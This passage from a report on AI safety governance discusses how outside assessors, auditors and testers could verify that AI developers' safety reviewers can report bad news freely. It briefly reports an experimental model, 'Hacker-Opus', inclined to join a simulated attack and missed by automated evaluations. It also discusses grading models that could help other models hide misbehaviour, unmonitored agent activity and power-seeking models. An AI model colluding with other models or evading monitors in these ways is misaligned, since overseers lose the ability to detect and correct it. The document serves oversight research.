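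Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but it is working mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

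#### Whom the assessors can talk to

OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

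For a technical question, a list of approved staff may do little harm, because the engineer who built a monitoring system is usually the right person to explain it. It is a serious obstacle to learning about undue pressure. Suppose that a company puts ten members of a 30-person team on the list, including one of the three who have been pressured. That person has a 50% chance of telling the assessor. The other two have to come forward knowing that the company will hear of it, so suppose that each has only a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that the assessor learns of at least one case is then

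1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.595

or about 60%, compared with 87.5% if the assessor could interview everyone in confidence. If none of the three is on the list, it falls to 27%.

#### What they can publish

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

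Attestation is useful for technical facts. An engineer may misremember how long a test ran, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for the correct figure. But if an employee describes pressure from a manager, the company would have to confirm its own misconduct. The assessor also has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and if only two people were in the room, this could reveal who talked. An assessor who wants to protect the employee may therefore have to drop the matter without asking for an attestation, and would then have no refusal by OpenAI to report.

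Independent evidence avoids this problem, but much pressure leaves none. Suppose that the assessor can interview the whole team at a candour rate of 50%, and that one case in four has left a document. The chance of hearing about a case that the assessor can also support with a document, and so publish without the company's help, is only

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.25)³ = 0.33

Internal messages would probably raise that figure, because people often tell a colleague things they would never put in a formal record. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors has access to OpenAI's internal messaging service, Slack. In the example of the failed relays, the tester needed chat messages to find out whether the design team had ever answered the engineer, and an assessor without them could not have found out.

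OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The restriction on OpenAI's requests is worth having, but some evidence would be both unfavourable and confidential, such as an email in which a manager tells a reviewer to drop a finding. In such a case, the restriction's value would depend on who settles a disagreement about the company's reason for the request.

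#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Von Arx objects that assessors with narrow tasks, approved contacts and no access to Slack have nothing like an employee's access. She considers interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks the four assessors are good choices, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that it and other companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He thinks this looks like a retreat and hopes the first phase will lead to something stronger.

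OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said that assessors have a process for obtaining statements about what they learn informally.

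The reply is reasonable for models and source code, where a mistake could expose valuable secrets and few outsiders have worked with such access before. It is weaker on interviews. AI companies may have no standard of their own, but the NRC has published a method in which its assessors draw names from the staff roster themselves, and OpenAI could have tried something similar in one team. Altman's phrase also set a higher standard than the company now applies, since an ordinary employee does not need permission to talk to a colleague.

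### Anthropic's promise

It is harder to tell how far Anthropic has kept its own promise of independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR, the assessment prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

The assessment shows that METR continued to examine Anthropic after the September promise, and that it could publish a result that alarmed people. It does not establish that Anthropic has kept the promise, because an assessor can estimate how much faster research has become from project records and measurements that the company supplies, without reading internal messages or choosing whom to interview. Someone checking Anthropic's progress should ask for the same kind of terms that Apollo disclosed about its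 work at OpenAI, above all the number of assessors, how long they stay and the rules on talking to staff. Until those terms are known, readers can't tell which company has come closer to what it offered in September.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its agreements. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety and accountability.

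These are allegations, and the number of incidents can't prove the allegation about culture. Eighty failures could come from a company that ignored its safety staff, or from one whose safety staff misjudged a new technology. To tell which, the court would need to know what reviewers had warned about beforehand and how managers had responded. It would also help to know how often reviewers delayed a launch, because a list of incidents leaves out the ones they prevented.

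The lawsuit could produce some of this evidence. Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. California could ask for the internal messages that the embedded assessors do not see, drafts of safety reviews with their edit history, and the agreements that departing staff signed. It could also try to obtain the file on the three dismissed researchers, which should show when the inquiry into them began. Former employees can be summoned to testify too, and a private confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse them. A company being sued must also preserve relevant messages that it might otherwise delete.

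OpenAI can resist some of these demands. It may argue that personnel files are irrelevant to the incidents, although an allegation about internal culture makes that argument harder to make. If lawyers directed the inquiry into the researchers, the company may be able to withhold parts of the file as legally privileged.

Testimony under oath is also a poor substitute for a confidential interview. Lying under oath is a crime, which should make outright denials less common, but witnesses give their names and answer in front of the company's lawyers. A current employee who would privately tell an assessor about a manager's remark may testify that they don't remember it. Each side's lawyers choose documents and witnesses to win the case, so even a large body of discovery evidence would not be a fair sample of how OpenAI treats its reviewers.

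The public may see only part of what the state obtains. Courts often allow companies to keep trade secrets and personal information confidential during a case, and if California and OpenAI settle before trial, many of the documents may never become public.

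## Testing the independence of an AI developer's safety team

Suppose the board of an AI developer hires an outside tester to find out whether the company's safety staff can report bad news. This invented company has 40 people in six safety teams, and another 12 left those teams in the past two years. The teams test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and build many of the safeguards that keep users from accessing those abilities.

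The order of steps used to verify independence in older industries also makes sense for an AI safety team, but such a team differs from a nuclear plant's quality department in ways that affect nearly every step.

### Choosing the standard

A tester at a nuclear plant can start from Appendix B, but the rules for AI developers are newer and more scattered. The table draws on *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

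| Standard | Main duties |
|---|---|
| The company's own safety framework | Whatever the company has promised to test for, and to do about the results |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories document who is responsible for checking that risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or a similar body (Gomez and colleagues). Independent outsiders evaluate their models (Charnock and colleagues) |
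| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. Breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation (Stelling and colleagues) |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers publish a framework that explains how they use third parties, and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with that section of the law (Charnock and colleagues) |
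| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary pledges by the companies that signed |

None of the duties in the table requires a company to prove that its own reviewers are independent. The independent evaluators in the EU code are outsiders who test models, and they could do that well without asking whether an employee had to soften a result. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code also leaves each company free to decide who provides its internal assurance and how to organise it.

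The EU code's provisions on risk culture and staff surveys are more relevant to whether a safety team is independent, as are SB 53's provisions on channels for reporting concerns. Surveys and reporting channels can supply useful evidence, but they have the same limits as Boeing's surveys or an unused hotline.

An annual audit under SB 315 might test independence indirectly. If the auditor has to check that the company follows its published framework, and the framework promises that reviewers are independent, the auditor has to test that promise. A company could avoid the test by leaving the promise out.

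The company's own framework is the best main standard, because managers can hardly object to being tested against their own promises. SB 53 also gives those promises some legal weight, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The tester should add three requirements from Appendix B: authority to identify problems, independence from cost and schedule, and direct access to senior managers. The report should state that these come from Appendix B and that the company never agreed to them.

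Many promises in safety frameworks are too vague to test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's 2025 policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. No record could show that Anthropic had broken this promise. Similarly, OpenAI's framework has an internal safety group advise on releases, but lets the company's leaders decide without the group.

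The tester has to restate each promise as a claim that records could disprove. For example, "The safety team reviews every major release" could become "For every major release in the past two years, a named reviewer signed the safety report before the release date, and nobody changed its conclusions afterwards". If the managers refuse to confirm this version, the tester has learned something about how far to rely on the original promise.

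### What a score for "speak-up culture" measures

The company may point out that an outside organisation gave its framework a good score. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture". On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each received 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation.

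Anthropic earned its score with a May 2025 policy that it has since replaced. The policy allowed staff to report breaches anonymously to the officer in charge, or to the board if the report was about that officer, and promised to protect them from retaliation. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

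These are good promises, but the score would have been the same if nobody had ever used the reporting channel, or if the company had punished everyone who did. Stelling and colleagues readily accept this limitation. They scored only what the companies had published, and they warn that companies may make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. xAI, for instance, released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its test results, although its framework had committed it to share evaluation results. The error can also run the other way, since a company that treats its reviewers well but writes little about it will score badly. (The organisation behind the study, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework, which is another reason to treat that score with some caution.)

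A tester can still use such a study as a list of promises to check.

| Promise in the framework | Evidence from practice |
|---|---|
| Staff can report concerns anonymously | A trial report that the tester sends with the board's consent, followed by a check on who could identify the sender |
| The company does not retaliate | Pay, ratings and duties of past reporters, before and after they reported |
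| Reports about the responsible officer reach the board | Dated board papers, compared with the channel's own log |
| No agreement stops leavers from discussing safety | The agreements that all 12 leavers signed |

Every check in the table would work just as well at a nuclear plant or an aircraft maker. The other steps need more adjustment.

### Reviewers who build what they review

Appendix B requires someone other than the designer to verify a design. Schuett (2023) writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that, at AI developers, the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who built it, though a separate team may test it again before release. He argues that researchers who want to release a model quickly may play down a worrying result, perhaps without noticing.

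Internal auditors may not judge work they did themselves in the past 12 months, a strict rule that doesn't transfer well from older industries to AI developers. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so 12 months would cover three releases. If only four people at a company understand its tests for biological risks, and each of them worked on at least one of the last three models, the rule would leave nobody to run the tests.

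The drug inspector's comparison of names does transfer, and it is easier with an AI model because software teams routinely record who made each change to their code and when. For each safeguard, the tester lists who built it, who designed the test, who interpreted the result and who signed the report.

Suppose the company ran 30 such tests, and in 12 of them the person who built the safeguard also judged it adequate. An outside engineer repeats all 30 and disagrees with four of those 12 verdicts but only one of the other 18. If it made no difference who judged the safeguard, there would be about a 7% chance that at least four of the five disagreements fell among those 12. The result suggests that builders judge their own work too generously, but it isn't conclusive.

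A researcher who reviews a safeguard she built and believes in can truthfully tell an interviewer that nobody has pressed her to change a finding. The tester should therefore also ask, "Who, apart from you, could have concluded that this safeguard doesn't work?", a question that older procedures can usually leave out. If the answer is nobody, the company has a structural problem even if its managers have done nothing wrong.

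### Models that do part of the reviewing

According to Charnock and colleagues, AI developers also extensively use their own models to grade other models during training. Anthropic, for example, has models score its training environments for incentives to seek power, and people then check the environments with the highest scores. If the models score a problematic environment too low, human reviewers may never see it.

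Interviews can't show whether anyone has interfered with a review done by a grading model, because no human reviewer has to be pressured. Someone can change the model's instructions, raise the score at which it alerts a human, or exempt some of the work from checks. These changes can also have innocent reasons, such as reducing false alarms that waste staff time.

The tester should ask for every version of the grader's instructions and thresholds, with dates and the names of the people who approved them. An outside engineer can then run the old and new versions on the same material. Suppose the old version flags 60 of 2,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a task) and the new version flags only 18 of those 60. A human expert reads the other 42 and finds real problems in 30 of them. The change therefore removed 12 false alarms and 30 correct warnings. If someone made the change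 four days before a release, the tester should trace it like any other downgraded concern.

A grader can also miss problems when nobody has interfered with it. Charnock and colleagues describe an experimental Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", that was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's automated evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it. METR's exercise at Anthropic also found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored, so an empty log could have meant only that the monitoring was not running.

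Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that a grading model might help the model it is grading to conceal bad behaviour. Human reviewers can collude too, but two models from one company may also share training data and methods, and so miss the same problems. The remedy is still to repeat some of the reviewer's work, so people, or a model from another developer, should read a random sample of the transcripts that the grader passed. If careful human readers find no problems in a sample of 299, the grader probably missed problems in fewer than 1% of the transcripts it passed.

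### Teams that keep changing

Annual organisation charts may be enough to follow a nuclear plant's quality department, but at an AI developer a team can appear, merge with another and disappear between two charts. Gomez and colleagues mention that Anthropic had doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and warn that when growth creates new teams, audit findings can go out of date long before the next annual audit. The tester should ask the personnel department for monthly lists of staff, teams and managers.

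Frequent reorganisation also makes retaliation harder to detect. Suppose six of the 40 safety staff objected to a release, and the company moved five of them to other teams within a year. If it moved only eight of the 40 in total, a random selection would include at least five objectors about once in 2,100 times. If it moved 24, this would happen about 21% of the time. In the second case, the transfers alone are almost no evidence of retaliation, and the tester has to look at where each person went. A reorganisation that sends most people to similar work but moves the objectors away from safety testing is still suspicious.

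The tester should date every conclusion and name the structure it applies to. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, which would fit between two releases. They also think evidence about governance stays valid longer than evidence about a model, because companies change who makes decisions less often than they change their models. That may be true of the board, but it is less likely to be true of the manager who sets a researcher's bonus.

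### Reaching 52 people

The tester should approach all 40 current staff and all 12 who have left. Private interviews can be arranged in almost the same way as before, but the people interviewed may have stronger reasons to stay silent.

Besides fear of retaliation and other reasons for caution familiar from older industries, Homewood and colleagues mention staff's desire to protect their high pay. Legal risk is another reason. If a review shows that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond properly, someone could later use the review in court as evidence of negligence.

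Suppose the invented company, like many technology firms, pays staff partly in shares that they receive in instalments over several years. An employee who loses their job also loses the shares they have not yet received, known as unvested shares. For a researcher with $2 million in unvested shares, even a 5% chance of dismissal has an expected cost of $100,000. Former employees may have kept the shares they had already received, but if the company is private, they may need its permission to sell them. The written release that the tester obtains should therefore also state that nobody will lose the chance to sell shares for taking part.

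Employees' shares may also change who applies pressure to drop a finding. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which employees acted dishonestly as a group when they shared a reward, and they suggest that a model's release or a rise in the company's value could have a similar effect. At a power station, the pressure would probably come from a manager with a schedule to meet, but at an AI company about to sell shares at a record price, it could come from a reviewer's colleagues. The tester should therefore ask about pressure from colleagues as well as managers.

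Most of the remedies Homewood and colleagues suggest, such as private interviews and anonymous surveys, are the usual ones. Their suggestion to pay bonuses for compliance is riskier, because staff who receive a bonus when the company complies with its framework have a new reason not to mention a breach.

#### Hiding individuals in a team of 40

With forty people in six teams, the average team has fewer than seven members. If the tester publishes no survey results for groups of fewer than ten, a team of average size can't have its own figure, so the tester should publish one figure for the whole unit, or at most two or three for combined teams. Technical details can also identify people. Dozens of inspectors might check welds at a large plant, but perhaps only one person at this company tests whether models can design toxins.

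An AI developer also has unusually good tools for working out who wrote an anonymous survey comment. A language model could compare the comment with thousands of messages from 40 known employees. The tester should keep written comments off the company's systems and paraphrase rather than quote them in the report.

#### Who asks the questions

Interviewees may hesitate to speak openly if they expect to meet the interviewer again as a colleague or a boss. Few people understand AI safety testing, so a researcher may one day apply for a job at the organisation now assessing their employer, and an assessor may hope to work for the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles in either direction.

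Suppose three of the invented company's 12 leavers now work for organisations that evaluate its models. They may know a great deal, but their new employers need the company's permission to keep evaluating its models. The tester should interview them like the other leavers, outside their new workplace, and should keep them off the testing team. If a cooling-off rule would exclude every assessor with enough technical knowledge, the tester can split the work between someone with no ties to the industry, who conducts the interviews, and a technical expert with declared connections, who checks the facts afterwards without learning who supplied them.

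### What the tester can expect to hear

Suppose eight people came under undue pressure, of whom four still work in the safety teams and four have left. Each has a 30% chance of being reached and telling the tester what happened. If these chances are independent, the probability that the tester hears from none of them is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so the tester has a 94% chance of hearing of at least one case. If the tester approaches only current staff, there are four possible witnesses and the chance falls to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

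| Whom the tester approaches | Chance of hearing of at least one case |
|---|---|
| All 40 current staff and all 12 leavers | 94% |
| The same people, when restrictive agreements halve the leavers' chance of talking to 15% | 87% |
| All 40 current staff | 76% |
| Ten current staff chosen at random | 27% |
| Ten current staff chosen by the company, none of whom came under pressure | 0% |
| All 52 people, after a dismissal has cut each person's chance of talking to 5% | 34% |

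The company can produce the 0% innocently, for example by offering ten senior people when all four pressured employees are junior.

A dismissal does more harm than the table suggests, because everyone hears about it at once. The 94% assumes that one person's silence has no bearing on another's. Suppose instead that the mood in the company determines what everybody does. Half the time, staff feel fairly safe and each pressured person has a 60% chance of talking. The other half of the time, a recent dismissal has frightened them all and nobody talks. The average is still 30% per person, but the chance of hearing of a case is now

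0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁸) = 0.50

A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence. If the tester initially saw a 30% chance that managers had pressured the team, hearing nothing would lower it to about 2% under the first set of assumptions but only to 18% under the second. Interviewing more people would not help, because under the second set the chance of hearing about pressure would be only 50% even with 80 pressured people.

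The tester can reduce this risk by looking for people who don't have the same fear, such as former employees who have secure jobs elsewhere and hold no shares in the company. Dated records also help, because fear of dismissal can't change what was already written. If the company dismisses a safety researcher during the test, as OpenAI did with three researchers soon after an outside investigation in 2026, the tester should report the interviews from before and after that date separately. A drop from five candid accounts in the first 20 interviews to none in the next 20 would be evidence that people had become afraid to speak openly.

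### Internal auditors who report to the board

Instead of using an outside tester, a company could set up an internal audit function that reports to the board, as Schuett proposed for AI developers in 2023. He argued that such a team could attend meetings, interview staff and find out whether people were following the safety framework or only ticking boxes. It could also receive reports from whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer sees signs that a model is seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal auditors could take the case straight to the board.

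Companies have been slow to adopt internal audit. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies they studied, including OpenAI and Meta, a score of zero for it. Those companies may still have internal auditors, since the study covered only published frameworks.

The main advantage of using internal auditors to test independence is that they remain at the company. They can read messages the company would never show an outsider, and check a year later whether someone who complained has been passed over for promotion. Their main weakness is that they have the same employer as the reviewers. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. An auditor recruited from the safety team may have to judge former colleagues, or safeguards he or she designed.

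Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. Outsiders make the work more credible, and the company can still restrict its most sensitive files to its own auditors. In the invented company, the head of audit could collect the records and outsiders could conduct the interviews. The outsiders should keep the list linking names to answers, because an internal auditor could be pressured to hand it over.

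### Third-party compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outside firm checks whether a developer follows its own framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from assessing whether the framework is good. They describe three versions of the review, which differ greatly in what they could reveal about the developer's internal reviewers.

In the "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. This review could find that the safety team reports to the head of product, but not that an employee was pressured. The "more ambitious" version adds an AI evaluation firm, internal procedures and staff interviews, and takes place every 12 months. The "comprehensive" version also covers operational and technical evidence, and the company publishes a summary of the results.

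Homewood and colleagues judge accounting firms strong on compliance work but weak on advanced AI, and evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research the reverse, so they suggest combining the two. Law firms may be better suited than either to interviewing frightened employees, because they have more practice at gathering evidence through interviews, and in many jurisdictions legal privilege can keep what they learn out of court. But privilege could let the company keep an embarrassing report secret, so the board should agree in advance to publish the main findings.

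Some of the proposed ways to save money would weaken a test of independence. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company appoint a coordinator for the review, involve its lawyers early and fix problems through an internal review beforehand. These steps would help an ordinary audit run smoothly. In a test for undue pressure, however, the coordinator would see whom the reviewers ask to interview, and the internal review would give managers time to find out who might complain. The coordinator can still handle the technical files, as long as the reviewers arrange the interviews themselves.

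A favourable result may cover less than readers assume. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside compliance reviews about once a year, but limited them to checking whether the company had followed its procedures. A reviewer could confirm that a safety report reached the chief executive on time without asking why its conclusion had changed just before it was delivered.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

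Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. The levels differ in how long the auditors stay, what they can see and whom they can talk to. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Access to staff | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Interviews with key staff about governance and reporting lines | $300,000–$600,000 |
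| 2, moderate | Interviews across safety, security, policy and product teams | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Interviews with all relevant staff, and continuous access to internal communications about safety and security | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Several independent audit teams, with interviews and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Neither would be enough to test a safety team's independence. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they collect more evidence themselves but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the parts they examine are typical. Both assumptions are false if a manager hides a finding and then helps choose whom the auditors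 interview.

A test of independence needs the staff access of level 3. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but much of what is missing is technology that interviewing 52 people doesn't require, such as reliable ways to track all of a company's computing power. The interviews would also be fairly cheap. If two interviewers spend 90 minutes with each person, they work 156 hours in total, which would cost about $47,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. Even if preparation and notes tripled that cost, the total would be less than half of the lowest estimate for level 1.

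A developer could therefore buy a level 1 technical audit and add level 3 interviews for a modest extra sum, so cost is a poor reason to refuse. The levels should also include access to former staff, which the paper's summary of them doesn't list. Former staff make up half of the pressured people in the example.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if companies adopt these audits. The paper's proposals on payment would partly limit that conflict of interest. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. In the invented case the board pays, so the tester should at least collect the full fee before delivering any findings.

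### Assessors with an employee's access

Charnock and colleagues propose that outside assessors work inside a developer continuously, with the same access as employees who assess similar risks or as senior researchers in the field. The developer would have to give them any further information they requested or tell them its specific reason for refusing. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months and control its text, while the developer could redact only sensitive information.

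These terms would solve several of the tester's problems. Personnel access could include meetings and messaging channels, where much of the evidence of pressure is likely to be. Long stays also give people more chances to talk. Suppose each of the four pressured current employees has a 10% chance of confiding in an assessor in any three months. If these chances are independent, the assessor has a 34% chance of hearing of at least one case within three months and an 81% chance within a year. Regular contact also makes it safer to confide, because one more conversation with an assessor who talks to the whole team every week would not stand out.

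Charnock and colleagues, however, want assessors to start with how developers monitor their AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models behave as intended. They suggest extending the work to other areas later. Because the plan was not designed to test a safety team's independence, a developer could adopt it exactly as written and receive no report on its reviewers.

One of their proposed methods, which could serve both purposes, is to ask technical staff whether current safety techniques will still work in three, six and twelve months. The tester can compare those private answers with what the company publishes. If eight of ten researchers privately expect a technique to fail within a year, but the safety report they helped write describes it as reliable, someone should explain the difference. The researchers may have meant different things by "fail" or changed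 their minds since the report. Drafts of the report would show whether a manager had removed their doubts.

Two features of the plan would need to change for this use. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies may supervise what assessors do, to protect trade secrets. This is reasonable when assessors are examining confidential code, but companies must not supervise interviews. Charnock and colleagues also propose that a senior employee responsible for safety be accountable for the company's response to the findings and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board. If an employee says that this executive told them to drop a finding, the assessor should go directly to the board.
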